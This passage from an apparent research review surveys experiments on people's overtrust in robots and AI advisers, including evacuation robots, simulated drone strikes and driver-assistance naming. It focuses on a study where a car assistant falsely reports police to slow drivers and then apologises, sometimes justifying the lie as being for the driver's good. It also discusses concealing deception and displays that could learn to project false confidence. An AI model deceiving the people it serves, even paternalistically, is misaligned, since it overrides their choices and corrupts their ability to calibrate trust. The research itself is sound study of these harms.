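These groups were small, so a result of 26 out of 26 is compatible with about one person in ten refusing to follow. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a similar outcome from a newer, larger experiment. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during what seemed to be an ordinary study with a robot. The robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% of the 112 participants across several conditions followed it.

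The reason people followed the robot in the mock fire is less clear. When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they did, but they may have inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. Many had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Someone who sees only one way out does not weigh p against anything. People would therefore not have to trust a deceptive robot to follow it, as long as it was the most conspicuous thing in the hallway.

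### Simulated evacuations

People have been much more willing to abandon a bad guide in computer simulations. Robinette and colleagues asked participants before each of two virtual mazes whether they wanted to use a robot. In the emergency version, participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". Of 60 people whose robot failed in the first maze, 31 used it again, compared with 29 of 30 whose robot had led them straight to the exit. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made little difference.

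In another version, participants stood to lose a one-dollar bonus instead of their virtual lives. After the robot failed, 42 of 60 used it again, although the share who said they trusted it had dropped by 53%. Some said a bad guide was better than none. The pretend danger therefore made people more careful, while the smoke in the real hallway did not.

A later series of virtual evacuations added a crowd. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, considered that people might prefer to follow other people over a robot. A robot either led participants all the way to an exit or pointed them towards another robot further along. Wagner reports what share of participants followed.

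| Situation | One robot leads all the way | Robots point from fixed places |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The crowd explains much of the apparent conflict with the mock fire, where no crowd ran the other way. It is fairer to compare the 60% who followed a robot on screen after a mistake with the 93% who followed or stood by one in the hallway. The crowd's effect also shows how much easier it is to deceive people who have no other source of information.

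Wagner attributes part of the remaining gap to the fight-or-flight response, which affects decisions but begins only if people believe they may be in danger. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because several volunteers in the mock fire said they did not feel in immediate danger, and participants followed the robot whether or not they found the scene realistic. The mazes also made people choose explicitly, which may have prompted them to think about the robot's record. But the robot in the 2023 experiment also offered guidance that people could accept or decline, and nearly everyone accepted.

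One simulation came close to testing a lie. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot first led participants in a figure of eight around office cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd ran left and the robot pointed right. In one condition, the robot asked people to follow it "because I know the closest exit", although the two exits were equally far away.

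The robot had made a visible mistake, and following it meant going against the crowd. Even so, about 44% of people followed it when it gave a misleading reason, compared with 22% when it simply asked them to follow. Only 12% followed when it gave no message, though that group came from an earlier experiment. In a second experiment, a long explanation added about seven seconds to the evacuation and persuaded no more people than a single sentence did, so a deceptive robot would not need an elaborate story.

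Virtual reality may narrow the gap between experiments on a screen and experiments in a real building. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated shooting in which a robot makes two navigation errors, then tells people to hide, and finally tries to lead them past open exits towards the gunman. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, so the researchers can see what people do without its advice and separate obedience to the robot from a tendency to hide or freeze.

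### Simulated decisions to kill

People may also accept a machine's advice because they have no way to check it, however much time they have. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

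The robot had introduced itself as fallible, yet people usually reversed their judgements when it disagreed. In the first experiment, with 135 people, they did so 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in such cases was 53.8%, compared with 72.1% for their initial answers. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3%, and accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 41.3%. Accuracy in the second experiment fell below chance because people's first answers were mostly right, so reversing them usually made them wrong.

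Participants could not look at the symbol again, but they could think for as long as they liked, so these results are not evidence about time pressure. Those who gave in to the robot had been less sure of their first answer. In the first experiment, their confidence was about 49%, compared with 66% among those who kept their answer. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no detectable difference to their judgements. The deaths were imaginary, but people were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

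People are more sceptical when a robot gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. Their written reasons may not match what they would do under fire. Someone who would reject a robot's opinion on whether a death is justified might also still accept its report that a building is empty, and that report could determine their decision just as effectively.

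### Time pressure and automated advice

Researchers disagree about whether a deadline makes people rely more on machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found more reliance under time pressure and other work that found less. In its experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

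They measured reliance by how far an expert moved towards the advice. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first said 40%, saw advice of 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. The experts relied on the advice significantly more when their time was limited. In about 7% of cases, bad advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Even with a time limit, the experts' first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the advice did, but an evacuee in an unfamiliar building may have no first estimate.

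Haste can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. In one condition, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. When the advice came with a written explanation, this time limit made people less likely to accept correct advice and less likely to reject incorrect advice. Across all the groups, the clearer effect of pressure was that people were less likely to reject incorrect advice.

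Participants took about 30 seconds per review when there was no time limit, but only about 20 when the limit was 30 seconds. They could have used the remaining time to check without penalty. A robot's false claim that "there's no time" might work in the same way, by making checking seem riskier whether or not there is a fire.

### From faulty robots to lying ones

Most of the robots and advisers in these experiments were faulty, random or sometimes wrong, rather than built to mislead anyone for a purpose. In the mock fire, the researcher steering the robot knew that the dark room had no visible exit, but the volunteers had good reason to think the robot was malfunctioning.

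The results are still relevant to lies, because a person who can't check a robot's directions can't tell a lie from a mistake. People will probably respond to both in much the same way until they learn the truth. After that, their reactions may differ depending on whether the robot lied (an integrity violation) or made a mistake (a competence violation).

A lying robot would also have advantages over a faulty one. It could behave perfectly until the lie mattered, whereas people could see the guide robots circling rooms. It could also choose whom to mislead. If the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment had disagreed only with correct judgements, and people had reversed those at the same 58.3% rate, accuracy would have dropped from 72% to about 30%. The robot actually disagreed at random in half the trials, which left accuracy at roughly 63%. The 30% estimate is probably too low,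 because people defended correct answers somewhat better than wrong ones, but a robot that lied deliberately would still do far more damage than one that disagreed at random.

There is some evidence from a robot with a false identity, though not from an emergency. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot, sometimes disguised as a food delivery robot, asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. About 80% of people who were alone let the disguised robot in. Across the experiment, 15 participants recognised that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in, even without a fire or a countdown to pressure them.

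These findings create a conflict for designers. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority and avoid question-and-answer sessions, because hesitation leads to deaths. This is good advice for an honest, working robot, but when a robot is lying, its commanding manner makes people less likely to doubt it, and its refusal to answer questions removes one of the few quick checks they have. Partly because of overtrust, the robots in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) do not guide anyone and only try to keep out of the way of people who are leaving.

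## The experiment in which a robot lied to drivers

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) simulated the hospital drive in *Lying About Lying*. They studied whether drivers slow down when a robotic assistant falsely reports police, and what the assistant can say afterwards to regain their trust.

### The simulated drive

Rogers and colleagues recruited 341 people online and 20 in person. Esposito and colleagues report that the online participants were 36 years old on average and mostly white, with more men than women. The in-person participants were 19 on average and mostly Asian or Pacific Islander, with more women than men.

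According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the experiment, participants first filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the assistant. Rogers and colleagues used the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which asks what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully or make errors. The simulation then told participants that they were rushing a friend to hospital, and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the assistant reported that its sensors had detected police ahead. It advised them to stay under the 20-mph speed limit, or the journey would take significantly longer.

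The program recorded each driver's speed. On arrival, a message told participants that there had been no police and that they had asked the assistant why it had given them false information. The assistant then gave one of five replies, chosen at random, and participants filled in the questionnaire again. Another 100 people online made the same drive with no assistant, so the researchers could see how many drivers would have kept to the limit anyway.

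### How many drivers slowed down

Without the assistant, 11% of drivers stayed within the limit. With it, 31% stayed within the limit online and 45% in person. The gap between 11% and 31% is too large to explain by chance, so the false warning did change people's behaviour, but most drivers still sped. Of every 100 drivers, about 89 would have sped without a warning, and the warning seems to have slowed only 20 of them.

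The 45% figure is much less certain because it represents nine people out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 66%. If people behaved identically in both settings, a gap as wide as that between 31% and 45% would still appear about one time in five. The difference in age could also explain the gap, so the experiment is not good evidence that people obey a robot more readily in a laboratory than at home.

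Georgia Tech also announced that people were 3.5 times more likely not to speed when a robotic assistant advised them. That number is almost certainly an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. Online, the odds of keeping to the limit were 31/69 (0.45) with the assistant and 11/89 (0.12) without it, a ratio of about 3.6. The proportion of drivers who kept to the limit was only 2.8 times higher with the assistant (31/11). Rounding could explain the difference between 3.6 and 3.5, but it could not raise 2.8 above 3.0. Readers who take "3.5 times more likely" in its everyday sense will therefore overestimate the effect.

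### Whether the drivers trusted the assistant too much

The announcement described the result as a sign of too much trust in AI. This is true in hindsight, since there were no police and any trust in the warning was misplaced, but the drivers had to decide before they could know that.

Suppose that slowing down costs 3 minutes and being stopped by police costs 10, and let q be the chance that the warning is true. (These numbers are invented.) A driver who obeys loses 3 minutes whether or not there are police. A driver who ignores the warning loses 10 minutes with probability q, so the average loss is 10q. Obeying is the better choice when

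10q > 3

which means when q is greater than 0.3. A driver who thinks the assistant is right only four times in ten should still slow down, even though the warning is more likely to be false than true.

Comparing the friend's chances of survival can give the same answer as comparing average driving times. In one example, the drive takes 7 minutes when speeding, 10 minutes within the limit and 17 minutes when speeding with a police stop. The driver knows only that the friend has between 7 and 17 minutes left, with every length of time equally likely. Keeping to the limit saves the friend if they have at least 10 minutes, a probability of 0.7. Speeding saves the friend only if there are no police, a probability of 1 − q. Keeping to the limit is better when 0.7 is greater than 1 − q, which is again when q is above 0.3.

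The threshold changes a lot under other assumptions. If police would stop only half of all speeding cars, a driver who ignores a true warning loses 5 minutes on average, and the threshold rises to 0.6. If an officer who heard about the friend would let the car go within 3 minutes, slowing down could never save time. But if the risk of a crash adds an average loss of one minute to speeding, the threshold drops to 0.2.

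Nobody asked the drivers what they thought q was. They had not used this assistant before, but some had probably used navigation apps that report police, and a car's sensors could plausibly detect things they couldn't see. In person, drivers who obeyed often explained that the assistant knew more about the situation than they did. That is a sensible belief about a machine that reports what its sensors find. The assistant had also told them that obeying would save time. On these assumptions, the 69% who ignored the warning online are harder to explain than the 31% who followed it. They may have distrusted the assistant, expected the police to be lenient, or driven fast because it was a game.

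The experiment also cannot show that a robot has any special influence, because no group got the same warning from a human passenger or a road sign. A sign reading "police ahead" might have slowed just as many drivers. A comparison group with a truthful robot would have helped in interpreting the trust questionnaire, since trust might fall somewhat over a stressful drive even if the police were real. That group would have been less useful for studying obedience, because drivers could not tell a true warning from a false one until the road came into view.

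Testing for overtrust would require telling drivers how reliable the assistant is. One group could be told that nine in ten of its warnings are true, a second group five in ten, and a third one in ten. If slowing down added 3 minutes to the trip and a stop added 10, drivers who cared only about time would obey in the first two groups and speed in the third. If the assistant slowed as many drivers in the third group as in the first, drivers would be relying on it regardless of its record.

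### Five replies to an angry question

The assistant's five replies differ in whether it apologises and whether it admits to deceiving the driver.

| Reply | What the driver hears | Apology | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | The car has arrived at its destination | No | No |
| Bare apology | The assistant is sorry | Yes | No |
| Basic apology | The assistant is sorry for deceiving the driver | Yes | Yes |
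| Emotional apology | The assistant is sorry from the bottom of its heart and asks forgiveness for the deception | Yes | Yes |
| Explanatory apology | The assistant is sorry, but expected an upset driver to be reckless and thought deception was the best way to slow the car | Yes | Yes |

Trust fell after all five replies, both online and in person. The in-person experiment had 20 people, about four per reply, so it could have detected only a very large difference between the replies. The larger online experiment found a difference for the bare apology, but the published accounts conflict on its direction.

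Georgia Tech announced that the bare apology repaired trust better than the other replies. Esposito and colleagues write in their review that it left trust at a significantly lower level than the others. In their table of results, however, they list a significant difference in trust change, with the bare apology "significantly lower than the others". If "lower" refers to how much trust the drivers lost, the table is consistent with the university's announcement, and whoever wrote the review's text probably mistook a smaller loss for a lower level.

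Two other errors in the same review make this more likely. It reports that 11% of drivers without an assistant exceeded the speed limit, but 11% is the share who kept to it. It also describes drivers as complying with "speeding requests", although the assistant asked them to slow down. The university's version included comments from the researchers, who were worried by the result and tried to explain it. They probably would not have done so if the bare apology had preserved the least trust. Drivers probably lost trust after every reply, but lost the least when the assistant apologized without saying why.

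The bare apology did better than an announcement that the car had arrived, which ignored the driver's question, so some acknowledgement seems to help. It also did better than the basic apology, which differs only in admitting the deception. The admission therefore seems to have somewhat reduced trust in the assistant.

### Why saying less might work better

Rogers's explanation is that people assume a robot that gives false information has malfunctioned. The bare apology doesn't correct that assumption, so drivers who hear it probably take the empty road as a sign that the robot made an error (a competence violation). Drivers who hear an admission learn that it lied (an integrity violation). Similarly, some players thought the robot Nico was malfunctioning when it announced false wins.

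Research on people predicts the same pattern. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants videotaped job interviews and asked them to act as the hiring manager. The candidate, an accountant, was accused of misfiling a client's taxes, either through ignorance or on purpose, and either apologised or denied it. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology if the accusation was ignorance, but more after a denial if it was dishonesty. An apology includes an admission, and admitting dishonesty is strong evidence about a person's character. Admitting ignorance does less damage because the accountant can learn the tax code.

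An experiment by Sebo and colleagues allows a closer comparison. In it, a robot broke its promise not to immobilise a player's spaceship. Players who heard the robot say it had pressed the wrong button and apologise rated their trust in it at 3.54 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7, while those who heard it celebrate and then apologise averaged 2.88. The second group was also surer that the robot had lied to them, averaging 6.50 out of 7 compared with 5.05. The robot had done the same thing to both groups and apologised to both, so the lower trust came from how it described its action.

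Even so, Rogers's explanation goes somewhat beyond what the driving experiment showed. Unlike the robot in the spaceship game, the driving assistant gave no excuse, so drivers may have imagined different ones, such as that the police had driven off. Machines also rarely use the word "deceived", which may have lowered the ratings by itself. A further experiment could add a group whose assistant apologised for a faulty sensor. The explanation would be much more secure if drivers trusted that assistant about as much as the one that gave a bare apology, and said that both had made a mistake.

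### When more trust is a worse result

Trust-repair experiments usually count a reply as successful if it raises trust, but after a lie that can be the wrong standard. Suppose a driver with the same 3 and 10 minutes at stake hears a second warning on another urgent journey. If the driver thinks the first warning came from a sensor that errs once in ten warnings, q is 0.9 and slowing down is sensible. But if the assistant reports police whenever a driver is in a hurry, the warning doesn't make police any more likely than usual on such a road. The chance is then perhaps one in twenty, and the driver should ignore the warning.

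A driver who has heard the full admission can work this out, but one who has heard only "I am sorry" will probably slow down again. The bare apology preserves trust partly by omitting the fact that would justify losing it, so the drop in trust after an admission may be well-calibrated rather than a failure of repair. Sebo and colleagues similarly warn that designers might pass off a deliberate act as an error, which misleads people about what a robot can do and what it is trying to do.

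Concealment may also work only temporarily. Sebo and colleagues report that in the research on accountants, a denial later exposed as a lie left the person less trusted than an apology would have. Cars keep sensor records, so an insurer or owner could discover months later that the assistant had detected an empty road. Rogers and colleagues measured trust immediately after the reply, before anyone could have discovered the lie this way.

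### Explaining a deliberate choice

Georgia Tech announced that, among drivers whose assistant admitted the deception, the best reply was the one that explained the reason for it. This fits other findings. Rosero and colleagues gave 1,565 people the vignettes from *Robot Deception*, some of which included robots that justified their actions by what they wanted. Esposito and colleagues report that such justifications reduced the loss of moral trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research on failures, where detailed, specific explanations restored trust better than generic ones.

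Yet an explanation may restore only part of a person's trust. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, simulated a military mission in which a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, led the way and warned of danger. After the pair ran into a hazard without warning, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Both explanations repaired people's ratings of the partner's ability, but only the explanation that described an error also repaired ratings of its benevolence and integrity. The results did not differ between virtual humans and robots.

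The driving assistant's explanatory apology also describes a choice, so by analogy drivers might conclude that the assistant works well but does not respect them. However, the assistant was trying to protect the driver, which should make it seem more benevolent than the partner in the military mission, which put the mission ahead of its teammate's safety. Unlike that partner, though, the assistant had lied. A single trust score can't separate these effects. Rogers and colleagues would have needed separate ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, like those Kox and colleagues used.

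Kox and colleagues also object that many experiments on integrity violations use robots that behave selfishly, for example by breaking a promise to win a game. Real robots are more likely to harm someone through a trade-off between two legitimate aims. The false police warning involved such a trade-off, between the driver's safety and the friend's time. The driving experiment was therefore more realistic than the spaceship game in this respect, though both took place on screens.

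The outcome of the drive may matter as much as the reason for the lie. Kox and colleagues cite experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues in which people judged humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by the results. A human passenger who lied to prevent a crash might therefore get more credit for meaning well than an assistant would. In Rogers's simulation, the car reached the hospital whichever reply the driver heard. If a message had added that the friend died three minutes before arrival, the explanation might have sounded like an admission of guilt. Sebo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot that justified its failure regained trust when the consequences were less severe.

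The emotional apology has a different weakness, which is that it adds superficial-state deception to the lie about police. An assistant that apologises "from the bottom of my heart" claims a feeling it does not have. Esposito and colleagues, who do not separate superficial from hidden states, class this as deception about the robot's own state. A humanlike manner can also backfire. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which people rated a humanlike robot's integrity lower than a machine-like one's when both gave the same apologies, denials and promises, so a plain apology may suit a car better than an emotional one.

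### Denials, promises and compensation

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, list four usual strategies for repairing trust: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. The driving experiment included apologies, one of them with an explanation, but no denials or promises.

An assistant could easily deny the lie by saying that the police had been there and must have moved on, and the driver could not disprove this. The accountant study suggests that denying dishonesty can work, but the evidence from robots is mostly unfavourable. In the spaceship game, players did not trust the robot significantly more when it denied a deliberate act than when it apologised for it. Overall, 43.9% of players retaliated at the first chance after a denial, compared with 22.0% after an apology. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused more discomfort than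 apology or compensation, whether the robot had seemed incompetent or dishonest.

Those robots denied something that people had just seen, which may explain part of the reaction. Blaming the other person may be even worse. Esposito and colleagues describe an experiment by Luc Wijnen and colleagues, with 14 adults, in which a robot denied its mistake and blamed a human partner. People then entrusted it with significantly fewer tokens in a game and rated it less kind and less responsible, though no less intelligent. The equivalent on the hospital drive would be an assistant that claimed the driver had misheard.

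Kox and colleagues note, however, that some experiments favour denials for integrity violations and apologies for competence violations, while others report the opposite. A denial on an empty road is also more believable than a denial about a button, and none of the robot experiments described here tested a denial that people could not check.

Promises carry a different risk. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that promises raised trust significantly in one experiment, but in another, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that did not respond. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also concludes that a robot should not overcommit itself after a failure. People can check a promise about accuracy over time, but a driver would have no good way of telling whether the assistant had kept a promise never to deceive them again.

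Compensation depends less on belief. In an online experiment by Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, a robot repeatedly let people down during a shared task, through either poor performance or immoral behaviour. Immoral behaviour did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective repair, and it also reduced discomfort. But a robot can only compensate people for losses that can be replaced. An assistant could make up for a wasted minute by finding a quicker route, but it could not make up for the death of a driver's friend.

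Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies, and suggested that robots should assess this tendency. Such an assessment could be useful to an honest robot that had made a mistake, but a dishonest robot could also use it to find the drivers most likely to forgive it.

### More than one false warning

The driving experiment included only one lie and no second drive, so it measured how people felt about the assistant, not whether they would obey it again. A small memory-card study by Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi offers some evidence on that question. According to Esposito and colleagues, the robot gave 37 people wrong suggestions, which were associated with less willingness to accept later ones. However, the participants could see when a card did not match, while drivers can seldom check whether a police warning is true.

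Research on repeated errors gives little reason to expect that the assistant could keep relying on apologies. In an experiment described by the University of Michigan's *Robot*, 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that after three violations, no strategy fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well by then, and denials worked worst throughout. Drivers would probably take repeated bare apologies as evidence of a serious fault. They might still consider the assistant honest but no longer accurate, and they would stop listening to it.

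These were mistakes rather than lies, as in most of this research. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, for example, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues examined apologies combined with warnings or promises after repeated failures in which a robot's words did not match its other signals. The difference matters to a driver because an inaccurate assistant may improve after a repair, whereas a dishonest one may only get better at choosing when to lie. *Lie, Repent, Repeat* (2024), a later paper by Rogers and colleagues, is about apologies after a robot has deceived someone more than once.

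Honest behaviour may restore trust better than any apology. In a reaction game that Marynel Vázquez and colleagues ran with 24 students, a robot sometimes announced the winners truthfully and sometimes adjusted the results so that losing players won more often. Esposito and colleagues report that trust rose when an honest period followed a dishonest one, and fell when the order was reversed. Discovering the lie did not discourage people from playing again. Little was at stake, though, and people may forgive a robot more easily for evening out a game than for delaying them in an emergency.

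When people learn of a lie could also matter. Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Kantwon Rogers* (2023) proposed comparing people who find out before, during or after an interaction, as well as a longer study of a deceptive language-model agent in education. The resulting thesis, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, covers people's expectations, the aftermath of deception and how people interact with deceptive agents over time. On the hospital drive, timing would change what a driver could do with the information. A driver who knew beforehand that the assistant sometimes invented police could lower their estimate of q and perhaps ignore the warning, while one who found out halfway could still speed up. The drivers in the 2023 experiment found out after they arrived, when they had no decision left to make.

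Researchers who study robot errors are also paying more attention to timing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) had a robot explain itself while the violation was still happening, partly because an earlier simulated evacuation had suggested that repairs offered only afterwards persuade fewer people to follow a robot. This approach suits a robot with an honest reason for its actions, but a lying assistant could not use it without giving up the lie. A driver who learned halfway down the road that the claim about police was meant to prevent reckless driving would no longer have reason to fear being stopped.

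*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned experiment on how the severity of a robot's error changes the effect of a humorous apology. In a simulated warehouse, participants will see a robot make a minor or a serious error and then apologise, with or without humour. The researchers expect a joke to help after a minor error, but to lose its advantage or do harm after a serious one. If they are right, an apology that works in a game might not be the right one for a car to give outside a hospital.

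## Driver assistance that gives a false picture of itself

The false police warning was a lie about the road, and drivers heard it only in a simulator. A different concern is that drivers of cars already on sale will overestimate what their cars can do. On the hospital drive, a driver who did so might turn round to look after the friend on the back seat while the car steers towards a parked lorry.

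Most of these systems are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Drivers can get the wrong idea of a system from its name, advertising or display, or because the car does not tell them about a limit or asks them to take over too late. Under the Sharkeys' definition, which requires only a false belief, all of these can be deception. Under definitions that require a purpose, whether they are deception depends on whether anyone chose to mislead the driver, and who.

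### Names

The maker chooses the system's name, so if the name misleads people, the deceiver is the maker, not the car. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, measured the effect of names with a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard two of five Level 2 system names, picked at random, and said what they thought would be safe to do while the system was on, so about 800 people judged each name.

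The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit organisation, published the survey, and InsideEVs' *IIHS* lists some of the results. For "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's system, 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise". Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The answers were also close to the reverse of the truth. Cadillac's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, as Digital Trends points out, while Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019).

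Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of people who own its cars. This is reasonable, since few of the drivers surveyed had used a Level 2 system, but other people also drive owners' cars. A more serious problem is that many respondents had probably read about Autopilot in the news, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the publicity.

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, avoided this problem by giving one real system two invented names. Working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, they trained 90 drivers who had never driven a car with Level 2 automation. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limits and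 the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. The drivers answered questions before and after using the system on a motorway for about 35 minutes.

Nearly all the drivers understood that they had to pay attention the whole time. Even so, 65% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable eating at the wheel, compared with 27% of the DriveAssist group. Global Fleet Management reports figures of 45% and 13% for using a handheld phone. The differences between the groups often remained after the drivers had driven the car, and some drivers became more confident that the system could handle situations that were beyond it.

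Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so their experiment does not show how much the name contributed. A British survey came closer to testing a single word. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the answers of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, polled by Ipsos in March 2025. The questions covered "Full Self-Driving", the name of Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, with and without the word "(Supervised)". The table gives the percentage who wrongly thought the person in the driver's seat could do each thing.

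| Activity | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take hands off the wheel | 35% | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| Watch TV on a built-in screen | 15% | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Use a handheld phone | 15% | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| Sleep or drink alcohol | 5% | 8% | 5% | 5% |

Adding "(Supervised)" to the name seems to help, though everyone answered questions about both names, and the contrast may have prompted some people to think about supervision. It helped less when Ipsos asked how much attention the driver must give. The share who said "none" was 12% without the word and 4% with it, but 44% gave a wrong answer for each name. With "(Supervised)", more people made the milder error of thinking a driver must be ready to take over only in some situations.

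Names that sound less ambitious may help less than they appear to. Only 26% of people were wrong about the attention needed for Ford's "BlueCruise", compared with 44% for Full Self-Driving, but another 47% said they did not know how much BlueCruise needed. Among those who gave an answer, 49% were wrong about BlueCruise and 57% about Full Self-Driving, which narrows the gap from 18 percentage points to 8. People who had driven with some form of driver assistance were wrong about Full Self-Driving more often than people who had not, by 52% to 38%.

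### Advertising and first descriptions

The maker also deceives customers when its advertising exaggerates, but salespeople can add errors of their own. Singer and Jenness cite a Boston-area study in which researchers questioned salespeople from six car brands without revealing why. Many gave inadequate or wrong information about safety systems. A salesperson who does not know a system's limits misleads the customer without meaning to.

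The effect of a misleading first description can fade as people use a system. In a 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness also describe, 51 people read about adaptive cruise control and then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. The participants' beliefs became more accurate as they drove. The group whose description left out the problems started with high trust but finished with the lowest trust of the three, so exaggerating what a system can do may not serve its maker's long-term interests.

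This correction works only for problems that drivers encounter. In the two-month road study of adaptive cruise control, drivers tended to forget limits they had learned about in training if they never encountered them. Drivers are least likely to learn from experience about a limit that appears once in several years, perhaps in an emergency.

In a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, people drove a Level 3 car, in which drivers may stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. Some received an over-favourable introduction that encouraged them to trust the car. They looked away from the road for longer than drivers whose introduction discouraged trust, responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash.

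### Displays that hide doubt

Some cars show the driver a simplified picture of the road, with the other vehicles and lane markings that the software recognises. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the lane ahead is empty, but draws the same clear lane as it would at 99.99%. If its estimates are accurate, something is in the lane in one of every ten such scenes, yet the display shows the lane as clear. This is a superficial-state deception, because the display signals an ability to see the road that the car lacks at that moment.

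The maker is deceiving the driver if its engineers left the system's uncertainty off the display to make the system look more capable. If the software is overconfident, the car has a fault, but nobody is deceiving the driver. The car itself would be deceiving the driver only if it had learned to display a confident picture because of the effect on drivers, for example because training rewarded it whenever they left the system on.

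Leaving some uncertainty off the display can also be good design. A driver who glances at a screen for half a second cannot read a probability beside every object, and trying to would keep their eyes off the road for longer. A simplified picture becomes misleading when the missing information would have changed what the driver did.

*Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021) describes simulator experiments in which 18 people used a more open display, which continuously showed what a Level 2 system had recognised. The researchers expected this to help drivers understand what the system could do. To measure the harm from a misleading display, researchers would need another group whose screen showed a clear road even when the system had missed something. They could then compare how soon each group braked.

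### Silence and late requests to take over

A car can also fail without any signal. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake on a two-way road in a simulator. The car controlled its own speed and helped with the steering. At times the automation failed silently, and only the driver could prevent a crash. Drivers felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or its actions seemed to conflict with their intentions. Gentle guidance through the wheel helped when it matched what they were trying to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) also concerns silent failures and describes a study of warning interfaces with 48 experienced drivers.

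Often nobody is deceiving the driver when a system fails silently, because a car cannot report a fault it has not detected. But if the maker's own tests show that the system misses stationary vehicles in low sun, for example, and the maker hides this from drivers to protect sales, that would be hidden-state deception. The maker would be deceiving drivers through a car that has no information about the flaw.

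When a car requests a takeover late, it does warn the driver, but the driver may already have taken the earlier silence as a sign that all was well. Singer and Jenness included an unexpected handover in their motorway drives. Drivers found a demonstration on the road the most useful form of training, but according to a fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), those trained this way were more likely than others to take five seconds or longer to respond. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. If it requests a takeover 100 metres before an obstacle, a driver this slow will respond too late, even though the request is truthful.

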